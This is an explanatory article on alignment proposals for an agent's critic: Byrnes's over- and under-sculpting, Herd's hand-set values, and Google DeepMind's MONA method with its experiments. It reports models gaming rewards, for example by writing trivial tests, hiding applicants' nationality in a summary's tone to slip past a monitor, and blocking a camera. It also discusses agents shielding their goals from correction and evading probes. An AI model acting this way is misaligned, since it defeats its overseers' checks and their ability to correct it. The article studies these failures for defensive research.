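Developers could use one probe for the reward and another only to check the result. The second would remain informative unless the agent's ways of evading the first also fooled it, which is more likely if both learned from the same examples. If developers discarded every agent that failed the check and trained again until one passed, they would also be selecting for agents that evade the second probe. This selection would be much weaker, because it would act once per training run instead of at every update,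 but with enough attempts it could still produce an agent that deceives people and passes both probes.

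## Proposals that change what the critic learns

Designers who can't write a reward that is safe to maximize could try to keep the critic from learning it too well. They could limit the critic's training, set some of its values by hand, or replace its long-range predictions with human judgement.

### Fitting the reward too closely or too loosely

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, considers an agent that keeps learning throughout its life, as people do. It learns facts, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and its critic learns what to want, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. The critic's learning keeps bringing it closer to the reward function, including the mistakes in it. An agent rewarded when people give it good feedback could eventually want to force them to.

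Byrnes calls this *over-sculpting*. One remedy is to stop updating the critic at some point while the agent goes on learning facts, but the agent may then keep a goal that further training would have corrected. He calls this *under-sculpting*. On this view, specification gaming comes from updates that make the agent's goals worse, and goal misgeneralization comes from the lack of updates that would have corrected them. More varied training helps with goal misgeneralization, but it can also give the critic more chances to learn errors in the reward.

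These names suggest a safe amount of training in between, but a commenter objected that an agent can have both problems at once. A small calculation shows why stopping early may not help. Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a camera, with +1 if the floor looks clean and −1 if it looks dirty. In training, the floor's appearance matches its real condition 90% of the time. The critic has one weight for a floor that is clean and another for a floor that looks clean. Both weights start at 0, and each update changes them by a tenth of the slope of the critic's squared error (halved to keep the numbers simple), in the direction that reduces the error. In the last two columns, the critic learns about real cleanliness three times as fast.

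| Updates | Is clean | Looks clean | Is clean, learned faster | Looks clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

If the critic learns both features at the same speed, appearance has the larger weight from the first update, so there is no good time to stop. If it learns about real cleanliness faster, perhaps because that concept is simpler, the designers could stop after ten updates and get roughly what they wanted.

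John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had described something like the second case in 2020. Byrnes sees no general reason to expect the intended goal to be simpler than its rivals. For example, an agent has to model people's beliefs both to avoid misleading them and to avoid getting caught misleading them. He expects the agent to first learn to avoid getting caught, because people get annoyed as soon as they catch it.

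### Blocking only some updates

Byrnes therefore looks for ways to block some of the critic's updates and allow others. He thinks human compassion partly works this way. In his account, the brain's detector of other people learns only when someone is present, so people don't unlearn their concern for absent friends.

An agent could also protect its own goals by avoiding experiences that would change them, as people avoid addictive drugs, or by altering its own learning rate. Byrnes expects capable agents to want to do this by default. He compares them to a man leading a campaign for nuclear disarmament who refuses a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. The tendency isn't inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they get older. Whether it helps the designers depends on which goals the agent has when it starts to protect them. Those goals could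 depend on the order of its training, or even on the random seed.

Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with changes in the concepts behind a goal. Suppose a critic gives a high value to human flourishing. The many things people associate with flourishing usually occur together, but new technology or cultural change could separate them. A person would then consult their feelings about the new case, but an agent without human social drives has nothing similar to consult. Its critic might favor one answer almost at random, or it might give every option a low value, which would leave the agent doing nothing.

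Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because they use "flourishing" largely as another word for "good". They judge whether something new counts as flourishing by whether it seems good to them.

A commenter replied that models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions learned from human writing and later training. The commenter also argued that people learn much of their morality from culture, since hardly anyone objected to slavery before the eighteenth century. Byrnes answered that he expects the influence of human text to shrink as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training.

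### Setting a value by hand

In 2023, Seth Herd proposed a more direct way to give a critic the right goal:

1. Train the agent until it has learned concepts such as human flourishing, but while people still control it.
2. Prompt it to think about the chosen concept, which activates the network's representation of that concept.
3. Raise the weights that connect the active parts of the network to the critic, so that the critic gives the concept a high value.
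4. Let the agent continue. It now prefers plans that it predicts will bring about the concept, and the critic gradually trains matching habits in the actor.

The designers don't have to decode the whole network, because the prompt finds the concept for them. But the prompt has to activate the right concept and little else. Suppose the critic's score is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ is how strongly the network represents people doing well, and x₂ is how strongly it represents smiling faces. The prompt produces x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.6, and the designers set each weight to ten times the activation, so w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 6. A plan that matches the prompt exactly scores 13.6. A plan to cover a city with pictures of smiling faces, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3, scores 18.

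Byrnes described a similar plan in 2023, in which designers would use interpretability tools to find the concept. He would also change the critic's update rule so that the inserted value could never fade and no other value could become comparably strong. Without such protection, ordinary training would reduce the inserted value as if it were an error, just as a single visit reduced the corridor critic's overestimate of square 2 from 12 to 10.46.

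But protecting the value also prevents experience from correcting it if the designers chose the wrong concept. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about this plan since 2023, because the meaning of a concept can shift even if its value stays fixed. Herd also worries that values may drift once people no longer control the agent.

### Habits and daydreams

Editing the critic may not be enough, because preferences can also be stored in the actor as habits, as in the dispute over heroin. If Herd is right that the critic judges outcomes whenever someone thinks ahead, the edit would change an agent's plans first and its habits later. Until then, the agent could still act on old habits whenever it didn't plan.

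A commenter on Herd's proposal doubted that a critic can safely assign value to abstract ideas. If the thought of freedom is enough to make the critic assign a high value, an agent could get the same effect by daydreaming as by achieving anything. The commenter thought a critic must be firmly grounded in basic needs. Even grounding it in social approval can go wrong, as when members of a cult keep rewarding each other with admiration.

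Herd answered that the critic learns to tell imagined meals from real ones, because someone who spends the afternoon imagining a meal is still hungry in the evening. This answer is less convincing for a value that designers have protected from change, because the protection could also block that learning.

Neither Herd nor Byrnes tested these plans on a trained agent. The closest evidence is the experiment in which an altered critic drew an agent to a patch of floor. It shows that editing a critic can redirect an agent, at least in a design where the actor follows the critic closely, but its target was much easier to specify than human flourishing.

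### Human approval instead of predicted reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the critic's long-range prediction with human foresight. MONA, which they developed at Google DeepMind, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that leads to the highest expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

so a reward at the end of a task can reinforce the first step. MONA favours the action with the highest

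rₜ + Aₜ.

Aₜ is an overseer's *approval*, an estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the action's consequences. In the temporal-difference error, it replaces γV(sₜ₊₁), the term through which a critic's mistakes reach the actor. Training can still use a critic as a baseline, but that critic predicts only the current step's reward and approval.

The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent uses an early step to set up a trick that earns reward later. Later rewards can't reinforce the early step, so the agent learns it only if the overseer favours it or it earns immediate reward.

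An agent can still become better than its overseer. In the original corridor, the coin gives a reward of 1. Suppose the overseer's approval for each step is the discounted value of the next square for someone who steps left or right with equal probability. On square 3, the approval is 0.64 for a step right and 0.30 for a step left. The agent learns to step right every time and earns 0.73 from square 1, while the random walker averages 0.27. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with this kind of approval, a perfectly trained agent always does at least as well as the policy used to calculate the approval.

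### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check how thorough they were. The program's score was the share of the ten tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The tests' score counted a tenth as much as the program's.

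Ordinary training invites cheating because it favours whichever tests bring the most reward over both steps. Suppose thorough tests score 1 and the program passes 70% of them, while easy tests score 0.9 and the program passes them all. If the test score is weighted by 0.1, thorough tests bring 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 in total and easy ones bring 0.09 + 1 = 1.09, so ordinary training favours easy tests. MONA uses only the first step's reward to train that step, which is 0.1 for thorough tests and 0.09 for easy ones, so it favours thorough tests.

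After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinarily trained models earned more reward, but the MONA models' programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

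This success may depend on the scoring model. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If it had scored easy and thorough tests equally, MONA would not have pushed the model being trained towards either, and the result would have depended on which kind that model already tended to write. The researchers didn't run that version.

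The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarized each application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary. In the data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

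The ordinarily trained model scored almost perfectly, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its later decisions relied on that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its score dropped sharply. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

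In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalizing them. The ordinarily trained model still hid the information in its tone, so the penalty can't have caused this behavior. The researchers suspect the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before this training.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is set in a small grid world with two boxes and a hole. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, so the agent can earn more by first blocking the camera with a box. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports the final rates from the original researchers' PPO data.

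| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| PPO with MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also removed the camera-blocking trick from an agent that used it every time at the start of training. The approval in this experiment came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed to optimize over several steps to do the task well. Longer horizons also made it more likely to block the camera, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the trick.

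### Where the approval comes from

Approval stops protecting against this problem if it depends on the action's actual outcome. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decisions and using its results as approval for the summaries. The agent learned to sway the frozen copy through the tone of the summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. They warn that a prediction market could fail the same way, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score without mentioning how the agent would get it.

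Filan sees the danger in an overseer who knows enough to foresee that a trick will produce a good result, but not enough to recognize it as a trick. An overseer who doesn't foresee the result has no reason to approve of the trick, and one who recognizes the trick will reject it. Lindner thinks the dangerous case is less likely than either of the others, at least when the overseer is a person thinking a plan through.

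MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this. MONA also can't guarantee that an agent won't carry out a harmful plan over many steps. The agent might have acquired its own long-term goal, or each step towards a bad outcome might happen to look good to the overseer.

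A commenter on the *MONA* post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah asked whether an agent that uses a computer would learn to please its overseer and never get anything done. Rohin Shah suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action. For example, if the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu, they can approve going back next. He expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

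For agents that take millions of steps, the overseer would probably have to be a trained network. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with two classifiers, one predicting whether the agent would do the task as intended and the other whether it would use the trick. The difference between their outputs served as approval. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

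That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that has barely learned the task has little opportunity to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating doesn't yet show that learned approval is safe.

### The cost in capability

MONA also stops an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. A program trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

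Filan is less sure, because the commentators didn't dismiss the move once they saw it. He suggests training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner expects the method could produce systems well above human level, since people can often recognize a good research proposal they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

In the programming experiment, the programs were better despite the lower reward. Performance suffers when the reward is reliable and the overseer is not. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

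### What each proposal needs

| Proposal | What has to be true | Tests on trained systems |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the critic's training | The critic learns the intended goal before the reward's mistakes, or someone can tell which updates to block | None by Byrnes |
| Set the critic's values directly | Designers can isolate the right concept, and its meaning and value last | None by Herd or Byrnes; a simpler edit redirected a simulated agent |
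| Replace predicted reward with approval (MONA) | The overseer can judge single steps, and the first step of a trick doesn't look better than honest work | Language models on two-step tasks and agents in small grid worlds |

The first two proposals were designed for agents that keep using a critic to plan, so they don't apply to language models that run without one. MONA doesn't need a critic, because it only changes which rewards count towards each step, so developers can use it with methods such as GRPO if they have an overseer who can judge the steps.
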